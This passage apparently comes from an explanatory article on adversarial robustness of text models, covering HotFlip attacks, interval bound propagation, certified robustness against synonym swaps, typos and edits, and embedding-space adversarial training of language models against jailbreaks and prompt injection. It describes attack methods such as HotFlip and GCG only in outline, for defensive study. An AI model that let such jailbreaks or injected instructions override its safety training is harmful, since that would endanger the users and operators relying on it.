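| HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |

A model trained with HotFlip looks more robust than it is if the developer tests it only with HotFlip. About two thirds of the sentences that survived the attack had a variant that changed the model's answer. For example, HotFlip didn't find the change from "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which reversed the prediction.

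The gap was much smaller when the attack had fewer variants to miss. For synonym replacements in the same reviews, the model trained on HotFlip was 76.8% accurate under attack and correct on every variant of 74.6% of the sentences. A sentence had at most 5,136 variants in that test, compared with 1.4 million in the test with three typos.

### Proving robustness with intervals

Trying every variant soon becomes impossible. If an attacker may replace every word of a film review with a synonym, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ variants, according to Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They and Huang and colleagues instead calculate limits on what the network can output for any of the variants. The method is called interval bound propagation:

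1. For each number in a word's embedding, find the lowest and highest value among the word and its permitted synonyms.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer can produce from inputs in those ranges.
3. Do the same for every later layer.
4. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no permitted replacement can change the prediction.

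Suppose a word has the embedding (0.2, 0.6), its only synonym has (0.5, 0.9), and a unit computes twice the first number minus the second. The unit outputs −0.2 for the original word and 0.1 for the synonym. The interval method allows any first number from 0.2 to 0.5 with any second number from 0.6 to 0.9, so it gives an output range of −0.5 to 0.4. This range must contain both real values, but it is three times as wide as necessary. The excess can grow with every layer, so the method may fail to certify a text that is safe.

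Developers reduce this problem by training the network to keep the intervals narrow. They combine the ordinary loss with the highest loss the intervals permit. Jia and colleagues also add a layer that rearranges the word embeddings so that synonyms fit into tighter ranges. Without this layer, they couldn't certify more than 52.2% of reviews in their development set.

Their best model, a convolutional network, was provably correct on every permitted variant of 74.2% of the IMDB reviews in the test. Its accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0%, so the proof missed very few of the reviews on which the model was robust. A model trained on random synonym replacements scored 35.2% under the same attack and was provably correct on every permitted variant of 0.3% of the reviews.

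Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on ordinary texts from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Once the model was trained, however, certifying 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

Huang and colleagues define typo attacks more tightly, because the intervals above would let the attacker change every letter at once. They calculate how much each single typo can change the first layer and multiply the largest changes by the permitted number of typos. On the film reviews, with up to three typos allowed, their model classified every variant correctly for 73.1% of the sentences, compared with 25.8% after HotFlip training. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 79.8% to 74.2%.

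Such a proof depends on the list of permitted changes. It doesn't cover a synonym that the developer forgot, and a listed word that changes the meaning forces the model to give the wrong answer. Merging all neighbouring words into one wouldn't help. Jia and colleagues calculated that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this would put 19,122 in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

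### Insertions, deletions and deeper models

Interval methods assume that the text keeps its length, so they can't easily handle added or missing letters. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate a number G that limits how much any one insertion, deletion or replacement can reduce the margin between the correct class and another. The number of edits that provably can't change the answer is then

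margin / G, rounded down

With a margin of 2.5 and G = 1, the prediction is safe against any two edits. This check takes one forward pass, but it can miss texts that are safe. For a convolutional classifier of AG's News, the method certified 38.80% of the texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. When the researchers tried every possible single edit, they found that 62.07% of the texts were safe.

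Accuracy falls much more here than with synonyms. The news classifier was only 74.80% accurate on clean texts. On sentences from film reviews, keeping G at 1 reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6%. Always guessing the more common class would give 55.7% on these sentences.

None of these proofs carries over easily to current language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that their method doesn't cover tokenizers or transformers, for which no finite G exists in general. Interval bounds become too loose in deep networks, and they produced no usable result when *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied them to BERT. That paper reports that its own method reaches a certified accuracy against word substitutions of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. SAFER, an earlier method in its comparison, traded clean accuracy, which fell from 96% to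 82%, for some robustness.

### Adversarial training of current language models

The main obstacle is still the amount of computation needed to find real tokens. With 512 candidates per step, 100 steps of GCG require 51,200 forward passes for one prompt, and a developer would have to repeat this search throughout training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such training as often impractical for this reason. Developers therefore often return to altering embeddings, now to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

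*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The developer changes the input by taking several gradient steps in embedding space, within a fixed limit, and trains the model to respond harmlessly to the result. A second term in the loss preserves the model's usefulness on ordinary requests. MixAT adds some attacks made of real tokens, with a comparable running time.

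Miyato and colleagues' objection still applies, since real attackers send text, not arbitrary vectors. *SecPO* (2026) tested whether this matters for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model has been asked to process. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none of the six versions of embedding-space training tested balanced security and usefulness better than training on a fixed set of injected texts.

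In one version, increasing the number of gradient steps from five to ten reduced the attack's success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, still above the rate after training on fixed texts. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 83.0% to 69.7% on school mathematics problems. The attack results agree with HotFlip's comparison, in which real flips protected the model better than noise. But they come from one fairly small model, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* notes that embedding-space training has often made language models more robust to several kinds of attack, with some loss of effectiveness.

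For models that rank search results or score answers, the same paper reports that training against replaced tokens or altered embeddings doesn't protect well against an attacker who inserts content into a text.
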